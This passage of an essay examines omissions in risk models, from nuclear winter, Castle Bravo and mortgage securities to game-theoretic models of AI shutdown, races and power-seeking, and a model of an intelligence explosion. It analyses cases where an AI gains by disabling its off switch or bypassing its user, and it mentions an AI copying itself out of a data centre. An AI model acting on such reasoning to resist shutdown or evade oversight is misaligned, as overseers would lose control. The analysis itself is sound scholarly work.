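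*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) confirms that physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory understood this reaction poorly. A paper published on the day of the test put the cross section of one form of the reaction, a measure of its likelihood, at 50 millibarns. By July, Los Alamos estimated 325 millibarns for the whole reaction, close to today's value of 302. The omission was avoidable, because physicists knew enough by 1954 about how lithium-7 breaks up that they should have expected it to yield tritium.

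Yet Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, call the usual explanation false. When Bates and colleagues simulated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield, and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own codes. Bates and Chadwick can only guess that the real cause may have been errors in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think nobody may ever fully understand it.

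They give no figure for lithium-7's share, and outsiders cannot run the laboratories' codes, so readers must take their conclusion partly on trust. But no such calculation ever supported the older story. The designers had neglected a real reaction and the bomb was far more powerful than they expected, so people assumed that the omission explained the difference.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco and four colleagues studied how smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would affect the climate. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, is often called TTAPS after the initials of their surnames. They combined a war scenario with models of how smoke particles clump together and fall, and of how sunlight, heat and rising air balance in a column of the atmosphere. They found that many wars of several thousand megatons could reduce daylight to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between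 −15 and −25 °C. In their main scenario, land temperatures stayed below average for about 300 days (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*).

The TTAPS group's column had height but no width, so the group could calculate temperatures over land and over sea but could not simulate wind carrying mild sea air across a freezing continent. Critics raised this at once, along with the lack of feedbacks and the crude treatment of how rain washes smoke out of the air. The group acknowledged large uncertainties. One-dimensional models were still useful because they ran quickly, and a National Academies review in the 1980s called them extremely useful for sensitivity studies, in which researchers vary one input at a time.

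Three-dimensional models soon followed. In 1984, *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, by Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, reported that temperatures in continental interiors could still drop well below freezing within days in any season. But average cooling in such models was generally milder than TTAPS had found, and by 1986 Thompson and Schneider thought the effects would be more like autumn than winter.

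Omitting a different process made the danger look too small. Sunlight warms dark smoke and makes it rise. If the smoke reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, rain can't wash it out. A later study of a large war, with updated models, found cooling of 7 to 8 °C that lasted for years, and still 4 °C after a decade. Those figures are drops in average temperature, whereas the TTAPS figures are temperatures on land, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference in duration, 300 days against ten years, is clear. A smaller drop that ruins ten harvests may be worse for a farmer than a larger drop that ruins only one.

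Including the oceans therefore lowered the estimated risk, while including the rising smoke raised it. A reader who had learned of only one omission would have concluded that TTAPS overstated or understated the risk, depending on which omission it was.

Researchers still disagree about how high the smoke would rise, which affects how long it stays in the air. If the amount of smoke near the ground shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every two weeks, but takes five years to do so in the stratosphere, then after a year almost none of the low smoke is left, while 82 per cent of the high smoke remains. Two groups have modelled the same war between India and Pakistan with the same climate model. Michael Mills and colleagues found that the world would cool by 1.1 °C in the first year and by up to 1.6 °C later. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos found no nuclear winter in any of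 their simulations. Most of the disagreement comes from how much fuel a city contains and whether the fires merge into a firestorm, which would drive the smoke upwards. In a third study, at Livermore, the smoke rose higher than in the Los Alamos study, but the effects did not last as long as Mills and colleagues had found.

Later research has replaced the original model but hasn't settled the original question. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still lists how high smoke plumes rise and how rain removes particles among the main unknowns. It adds that some earlier studies assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely.

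### Sea level in 2007

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected that the sea would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s across six emissions scenarios. Its models covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers, and snowfall and melting on the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica.

Ice sheets also lose ice when glaciers slide into the sea, and this flow can speed up. The IPCC included the flow at the rate measured between 1993 and 2003, but left out any rapid acceleration because there was no agreed way to model it. It disclosed the omission in the heading over the numbers, which read "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". As an example, it said that if the flow increased in step with global temperature, the top of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, and that it could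 not rule out a larger increase.

There was also evidence that such changes happen. After Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up in 2002, the glaciers behind it flowed several times faster.

| IPCC report | High-emissions range | Ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m by the 2090s | Continues at recent rates |
| 2013 | 0.45–0.82 m by 2081–2100 | Some acceleration |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 | Acceleration; nearly 2 m not ruled out |

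The bottom of the 2021 range is above the top of the 2007 range, although the scenarios and dates differ slightly and ice flow explains only part of the increase.

The 2007 range was accurate as labelled, but people could easily quote the numbers without the label. A planner who did so was in effect assuming zero acceleration, which few glaciologists would have given as their best guess. The IPCC gave no estimate of the acceleration because it could not defend one, but users of the report still needed one.

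A much simpler model included the missing process indirectly. In 2007 Stefan Rahmstorf assumed that the rate of sea-level rise is proportional to how much the world has warmed, fitted this relationship to twentieth-century data, and projected a rise of 0.5 to 1.4 metres by 2100. The past record reflects every process that affected sea level, so he did not need to identify them. But ice sheets contributed little in the twentieth century, so his fit could not show how they would behave in a much warmer one.

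### Mortgage securities before 2008

Banks turned mortgages into securities by pooling thousands of them and selling claims on the repayments in layers. The lowest layers absorb the first losses, so the top layer loses money only if very many borrowers default. Rating agencies had to judge how likely that was, which depends heavily on whether borrowers default independently or all at once, for example because house prices have fallen across the country.

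The models did not ignore this. A standard one, the Gaussian copula, gives each borrower a score,

*X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z*,

where *M* is the state of the economy, which all the borrowers share, and *Z* is the borrower's own luck. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off, and the correlation *ρ* sets how much of the score is shared. Suppose that each loan has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, that lenders recover nothing from a default, and that the top layer loses money once more than 20 per cent of the loans have failed. For a very large pool the model gives:

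| Correlation *ρ* | Chance that the top layer loses money |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically zero |
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% |

The expected number of defaults is the same in every row.

Banks then took middle layers from many pools and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Suppose a CDO holds 100 such layers, each with a 2.3 per cent chance of being worthless. If the pools are independent, the chance of losing more than 20 layers is less than one in a trillion. If a single housing market drives all the pools, the layers fail together, and that chance rises to about 2.3 per cent.

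Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that Standard & Poor's estimated that collateralised debt obligations with its top rating had a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and that about 28 per cent of them defaulted. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

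The usual explanation is misjudged correlation, but lenders had also made many loans to people who were unlikely to repay them. If the correlation in the model above stays at 0.05 but each loan's chance of default rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the risk to the top layer rises from 0.01 to about 17 per cent, a bigger change than any in the table. The two errors are hard to separate afterwards because falling house prices made defaults both more likely and more correlated.

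Analysts could have noticed either problem. They entered the correlation themselves, so they could have varied it, and they knew that their data came mostly from years of rising house prices. David Li, who had introduced the copula method to credit markets, warned in 2005 that the danger lay in believing everything it produced.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Despite these failures, a model of a catastrophe can be reliable without being detailed, as a calculation from Los Alamos shows. Scouras and colleagues recount that early in the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse in a chain reaction that would envelop the planet. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the case against this in a report of August 1946. By then several bombs had gone off, and the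 decision to test the first one had been based on earlier versions of the argument.

The fire can spread only if fusing nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so they assumed a rate far higher than they had reason to expect. For the losses, they counted the energy that fast-moving electrons give off as light. The losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb.

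This is a very poor description of an explosion, since it badly overstates how fast nitrogen burns. But if the true gains are smaller than the assumed ones, and the true losses are at least as large as those counted, the true safety factor must be above 1.6. If the assumed rate of fusion is ten times too high, for example, the safety factor is 16 and the verdict is the same. The physicists needed to know only that their error overstated the danger, not how large it was. The earlier bound on how quickly an AI agent could copy itself out of a data centre worked in the same way.

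Kelvin also tried to err on the safe side. He explained in 1895 that he had deliberately chosen a high melting temperature for rock to avoid underestimating the age of the Earth. A more realistic temperature would have cut his estimate to roughly a tenth. But leaving out convection lowered the estimate by a factor of more than 20, which outweighed the effect of the high temperature. A bound holds only if the errors in the safe direction outweigh the rest. This is easy to check for the numbers in a model and much harder for processes that nobody has thought of.

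Even when the direction of a model's error is known, whether that error is safe depends on who is using the result. The 2007 sea-level range was probably too low, and an underestimate is unsafe for anyone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

The margin of 1.6 in the Los Alamos report was thin, and an overlooked source of energy worth more than 60 per cent of the gains would have erased it unless the inflated fusion rate made up the difference. The report argued that very large fireballs would also lose energy as electrons collided with light, which would widen the margin, but the 1.6 did not include this effect. It concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, and that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. It did not estimate the probability that the calculation contained a mistake. In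 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis, which found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

### Kinds of omission

The omissions in these cases fall into a few kinds, and each suggests a question to ask about a new model.

| Kind | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Smoke absorbs sunlight, rises and so lasts longer | Does the outcome change the conditions that produced it? |
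| Missing pathway | Moving rock carries heat out of the Earth | Could the same thing happen by another route? |
| Dependence between failures | One housing market affects thousands of loans | What single event could make many parts fail? |
| Missing space or time | A column of air has no ocean beside it; glaciers speed up during the century | What is happening next door, and what will have changed later? |

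These kinds of omission overlap. Kelvin left out a pathway because he judged rock by how it behaves over hours, which is a mistake about time. Variation in people's social lives misled COVID-19 modellers, but this was also a mistake about time, because they took temporary differences for permanent ones. Castle Bravo would be a missing pathway if lithium-7 had caused the surprise, but it can't be classified because the cause is unknown.

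Knowing the kind of omission helps an analyst judge how hard it will be to repair. An analyst can add dependence between failures with a single number, though finding the right number is harder. Adding spatial variation to the nuclear winter model required a different type of model and much more computing. Improving the existing parts of a model does not make up for a missing one. In the 1890s, Kelvin and others worked hard to measure the conductivity of rock, and the better data moved his estimate of the Earth's age further from the truth.

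### Why a list of failures can mislead

These cases can't be used to estimate how often models fail, because historians write about the most dramatic failures. Suppose experts carry out 1,000 risk assessments, all of which leave something out. Historians might write about the same half-dozen whether the omissions overturned 50 assessments or 500. Assessments that left out something harmless attract no attention, and there may be a great many of them.

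Hindsight also makes the omissions look easier to spot than they were. Kelvin dismissed Perry's correct idea for a bad reason, but he had already rejected other ideas about the Earth's heat for good ones. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions kept the interior hot in an endless cycle, and Kelvin correctly objected in his 1862 paper that this was like expecting a clock to wind itself for ever. The mathematician Siméon Poisson had suggested that the Earth once passed through a hotter region of space. Kelvin calculated that if this had happened between 1,250 and 5,000 years ago, the region would have been 25 to 50 °F warmer than the Earth's surface is now, which human history rules out. A passage more than 20,000 years ago would have needed enough heat to destroy plants and animals. We would also need to count wrong suggestions like these to judge how seriously to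 take the next person who says that a model leaves something out.

The sample also excludes any error that would have killed everyone. If the Los Alamos physicists had been wrong that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record the mistake. Our survival is therefore weak evidence that their method was sound, so the method has to be judged on the physics.

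## Game models of AI shutdown and AI races

Physicists could check the Los Alamos calculation against what they knew of physics. Less of a game model can be checked this way, because the modeller chooses what the players want, what they know and which moves they have, and any of these choices can determine the conclusion. Two families of games in the AI debate show how much depends on these choices, since later researchers changed one assumption in each and kept nearly everything else. One family models whether an AI system would let people switch it off, and the other models whether competing developers would neglect safety.

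### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Others reply that a machine has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this dispute as a game between a human and a robot.

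The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be positive or negative. It has three moves:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then allows the action, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The human and the robot receive the same payoff, so any outcome that is good for the human is equally good for the robot. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

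Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, only the good action goes ahead, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the robot does best to leave its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because the human's decision gives the robot information about *U* without reducing its payoff.

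The advice has to depend on *U*, though. If lightning triggered the off switch 40 per cent of the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and get 2.

People fall somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting yields

*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e*.

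Acting at once becomes the better choice when the human's error rate, *e*, exceeds 0.4, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted without asking. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer only to a human who errs less often than it does, so a more confident robot defers to fewer people.

| Human's error rate | Waiting, if the robot is 60% sure (acting yields 2) | Waiting, if the robot is 95% sure (acting yields 9) |
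|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10% | 5 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 4.5 |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. The probability that this person allows an action is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the action's value to the person and a larger β means a worse judge. With β at 10, the person errs 27 per cent of the time when the size of *U* is 10, but only about once in 22,000 decisions when it is 100. Deference therefore looks best when the stakes are highest. This pattern of error may be realistic for choices that are simple but important. But the most consequential decisions about an advanced AI system could also be the hardest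 to understand, so people might err more often as the stakes rose.

A designer can make a robot more willing to wait by making it less sure of what people want, but a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants will often propose the wrong action. Simulations in the paper suggest that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The human is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. In the example, a robot that could learn the exact value of *U* this way would get 6, whereas waiting for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time yields 5.

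The game refutes the claim that every goal-directed machine must resist being switched off, because a robot that shares our aims and is unsure what they require has a reason to let us decide. It can't test the argument for extinction from misaligned AI, because that argument's first premise is that people will fail to give an AI the goals they intend, and the game defines the robot's payoff as the human's payoff. Suppose the robot instead received 1 whenever the action went ahead, whatever that did to the human. Acting at once would then yield 1 and waiting for a perfect judge would yield 0.6, so the robot would disable the switch. The result therefore depends on the shared payoff, and the game doesn't show how to build a robot that has it.

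### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. A footnote in the paper covers the possibility that the two have different information, but its only example is a robot that lacks some fact the human has. People worry about shutdown mostly because of powerful AI systems, which may well know things their users don't.

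Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, written either for the old version ("legacy") or for the new one ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

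| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Not running the code yields 0. As before, both sides receive the same payoff, and this human is perfectly rational.

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, the average payoff from running the code is (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so she switches the assistant off. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2, so she allows the code to run. They get nothing half the time and an average of 2 the other half, for an overall average of 1.

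The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only when the code is modern, because modern code can crash the computer on the wrong version, while legacy code does little harm. Since the assistant asks only about modern code, the human can infer that the code is modern whenever it asks, and she allows it to run only on version 2.0.

| Plan | Legacy on 1.0 | Legacy on 2.0 | Modern on 1.0 | Modern on 2.0 | Average |
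|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant always waits | 0 | −1 | 0 | +5 | 1 |
| Assistant runs legacy code, waits with modern code | +3 | −1 | 0 | +5 | 1.75 |
| Assistant reports the type of code, then always waits | +3 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 2 |

The second plan is the best one available when the human and the assistant cannot talk, so always deferring is no longer optimal. The human makes no mistakes and the assistant has the right goal, so the difference in what they know is enough to produce this result.

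One remedy is for the assistant to tell her what the code is, as in the last row. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. The same holds if the human already knows everything the assistant knows, as in the original game. But sharing only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always wait if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the full number, it should run one type of code without asking. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets to decide less often. Giving the assistant a slightly larger set of messages can also make it defer less. An AI system with more relevant information than a person has time to read would be in a similar position, because it could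 pass on only part of what it knows.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses its user only when this benefits her can still be a concern, because the payoffs may not capture everything people want. Someone might accept a lower average payoff in exchange for always making the final decision. In the file example, guaranteeing this lowers the average payoff by 0.75 when the user and the assistant can't communicate. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

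In the later model, uncertainty still gives the robot a reason to consult people, but the robot can sometimes gain by bypassing a rational human. The earlier result that it never gains this way depended on the human knowing at least as much as the robot.

Both games last a single round, and asking the question does not reduce the payoff in either. If asking reduced the payoff by more than 4 in the first example, even a perfect judge would not be worth consulting. Both games also start with an AI that already has its goal and calculates the best way to pursue it. Developers train AI systems, and a trained system might learn to defer when deferring earns approval, or might acquire a goal that nobody intended. Neither game can be used to determine whether training will produce the shared payoff.

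### Races that the leader always wins

The shutdown games have only one AI system and one human, so they don't include the pressure to build AI before a rival does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins.

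The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival's AI works. With an enmity of 1, the rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

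For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 | 0 |
| Only their own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

A team that knows neither team's capability gains nothing by taking risks. If it lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, but this is cancelled out by an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, because it would probably lose if it were careful. When both capabilities are public, close races are the most dangerous. The weaker team has nothing to lose in this example, so it would give up all safety to overtake the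 leader. A leader who is ahead by 0.1 can therefore keep a safety level of only 0.1 without being overtaken, which makes the risk of disaster 90 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the danger increases with how much the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but their formulas allow exceptions, which they discuss later in the paper. For example, when the enmity and *μ* are both 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each of two teams knows only its own capability, but 67 per cent if both capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when neither team knows either capability, though it's hard to see how a real developer could know nothing about its own progress. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively in this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

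### Races with some luck

In real research the best team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but let luck play a part. They describe the certain victory of the highest scorer as a strong assumption, because it requires perfect knowledge of how research effort turns into success. In their version, two states compete, and the chance that the first one wins is

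*exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))*,

where *k₁* and *k₂* are the two scores, each a state's capability minus its safety. The number *m* is the race's "decisiveness". When *m* is zero, the winner is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the highest score wins for certain, and in the case of public information Emery-Xu and colleagues recover the earlier model's results.

The effect is easiest to see when two states are equally capable and know it. With an enmity of 1, each state's payoff is its safety level times its chance of winning. Starting from a tie, a state that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by about *mx*/4. In equilibrium this gain offsets the extra risk, so each state's safety level is 2/*m*, or 1 if *m* is below 2.

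| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 in score | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 100% |

The two states have the same capabilities and enmity in every row. Disaster is certain in the earlier model because even the smallest sacrifice of safety would win the race. When luck matters enough, sacrificing safety raises a state's chance of winning too little to be worthwhile.

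This also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when it was below. With public information, some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others learn that they are close and cut corners. Luck weakens the incentive to cut corners, because rivals in a close race gain much less by doing so.

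A government deciding whether to reveal its progress would therefore need to know *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to measure. They suggest inferring it from how much certainty researchers express. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the project. These changes are consistent with a rise in decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would explain much of the same behaviour.

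Another historical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues fits their model less well. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a risky response by a state that thought it was losing. But disaster in their model comes from neglecting safety while developing a technology, whereas the danger in the missile race was mainly that there would be more missiles. Applying the model to the missile race therefore changes what its equations mean.

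Most of the analysis also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the version where the loser's safety matters too, the risk is higher because each state receives less of the benefit of its own caution. This version may be closer to AI, where several developers can release dangerous systems regardless of who finishes first.

Both race models could inform an argument that competition leads developers to neglect safety, since they contain rivals, a choice of safety level and a reward for winning. They can't help to show that AI is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly assume some probability of disaster, which rises as a team takes fewer precautions. In both models, the AI has no goals and makes no moves, developers can't sign an agreement, and no regulator can stop them.

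Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, depends on estimated payoffs. People who favour racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, often describe the race this way. Suppose that a country's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 1 if only its rival does. Racing is then always the better choice, though both countries would do better if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes such payoffs, arguing that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be overestimated and that it makes rivals more likely to race. If the added risk lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. Racing is still the better reply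 to a rival who races, so a country's best choice now depends on whether it trusts its rival to hold back.

### What "most reward functions" means

The race models leave out the AI's goals, and the off-switch game assumes they are good. A third approach is to try to predict what an AI would do without knowing its goals. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, are useful for many different goals.

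Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They study an agent that moves between states of a Markov decision process. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

*POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]*.

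Here *R(s)* is the reward in the state and *V\** is the most reward the agent can collect from there onwards. *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *E* is the average over a range of possible reward functions. Power is therefore the ability to do well at many goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end has a power of 1/2, while one that can move at once to either of two states and stay in whichever it prefers has a power of 2/3.

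Turner and colleagues prove that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions in many environments where someone can shut the agent down. Their proof uses symmetries similar to the one in this small example. An agent can accept shutdown, which is one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. It cares only about the final outcome. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the best reward falls on shutdown in only 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75 per cent, the agent should stay on. This holds for any four different rewards, because staying on leads to more outcomes than shutdown does.

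The theorem supports the idea that an AI could seek power without a human-like desire for it. But Turner and colleagues study only optimal policies. They expect later work to extend the theory to policies that systems actually learn, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what decision theory implies about a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. He separates the claim that power would be useful to the agent from the claim that pursuing power would be rational. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become one, since trying takes time and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by first developing new technology. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not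 show*, also argues that the usual statement of instrumental convergence conflates these two claims.

A penalty for staying on also matters in the small example. If the four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and staying on reduces the agent's reward by a fixed 0.25, the share of reward functions that favour staying on falls from 75 to about 50 per cent. A count that ignores such penalties can therefore show a strong tendency to stay on where there is none.

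Gallow finds some biases in an agent with random desires. It is more likely than chance to preserve its desires, to leave less to luck and to choose acts that give it more choices later. The last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, so the two analyses are closer than their titles imply. But Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as surviving or gaining power in the ordinary sense, though they may coincide in a particular decision. An agent can also gain choices without taking any from people. He concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

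Both analyses count or sample goals, whereas developers select them, however imperfectly. If 99 per cent of training runs produced one of the 6 assignments that favour shutdown, agents would nearly always accept shutdown, even though most reward functions favour staying on. But if developers reward a system for finishing long tasks, they may favour goals that it can't achieve while it is off, and 75 per cent would then be an underestimate. The system may also not maximise any fixed reward function, in which case the theorem doesn't directly apply.

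Going from a claim about "most reward functions" to one about "most trained systems" requires a further premise about which goals training tends to produce. The off-switch game assumes that the AI's goal is exactly to satisfy the human, while the count of 18 to 6 assumes that its goal has no connection with what anyone wants. Both assumptions are extreme. Developers try to get close to the first, but neither the game nor the count can show how close they get.

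## Growth models of AI that improves itself

The shutdown and race games take the abilities of AI systems as given. Another argument about AI risk concerns how quickly those abilities could grow once AI systems do AI research themselves. It has three steps:

- AI systems become able to do the work of AI researchers.
- Better algorithms, the methods by which developers train and run AI, let the same computers run more of these artificial researchers.
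- The extra researchers find improvements faster than further improvements become harder to find.

If all three steps hold, progress keeps speeding up without any new chips. People call this a software-only intelligence explosion, and they worry about it partly because it would leave little time to add safeguards.

The usual objection is that ideas need testing. AI researchers test them largely by training AI systems, which takes computing power, or "compute". A laboratory with a million artificial researchers and no extra chips might just have more researchers waiting to use the same chips. Supporters reply that researchers with more time could design better experiments, choose among them more carefully and learn more from small ones.

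A model needs labour and compute as separate inputs to test whether a shortage of compute would slow AI self-improvement, and it has to leave open how far one can replace the other. Compute can never run short in a model that treats research as labour alone, while a model in which every discovery takes a fixed amount of compute rules out making up for a shortage with more labour.

### Labour, compute and the elasticity of substitution

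Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build a model of this kind. Let *A* be the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, *K* its research compute and *L* its research labour. Algorithms improve at the rate

*dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ*.

*F* combines compute and labour into a single quantity, research effort. The number *φ* describes how past progress affects later progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and *θ* is a scaling factor. Research effort is

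*F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*,

where *γ* is the weight on compute. When *σ* is exactly 1, this formula breaks down and *F* is *K^γ × L^(1−γ)* instead.

The important number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, like cooks and ovens in a bakery. Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. If compute stays fixed while labour grows, research effort grows as follows:

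| Labour rises | *σ* = 2.58 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 35-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold |
| 10,000-fold | about 3,200-fold | 100-fold | just under 2-fold |

In the last column, no number of researchers can double the original effort. In the first, compute is hardly a constraint.

Now suppose that somebody invents an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher and takes *c* units of compute to run. Labour becomes the human researchers plus *A × K_inf / c* artificial ones, where *K_inf* is the compute available for running them. Better algorithms therefore supply more labour, which improves the algorithms again. With all hardware fixed, Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for explosive growth:

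| Elasticity | Growth is explosive if |
|---|---|
| *σ* below 1 | *φ* > 1 |
| *σ* equal to 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 |
| *σ* above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

When *σ* is above 1, artificial researchers eventually do nearly all the work, so research effort grows in proportion to *A*, and the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* to the power *φ* + *λ*. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 1 a year. If this exponent is 0.9, *A* reaches about 29 after four years. If it is 1, *A* grows exponentially and reaches about 55 in the same time. If it is 1.2, *A* reaches 3,125 after four years and becomes infinite after five. No real quantity can become infinite, so the last result means only that growth would accelerate until something outside the equation stopped it.

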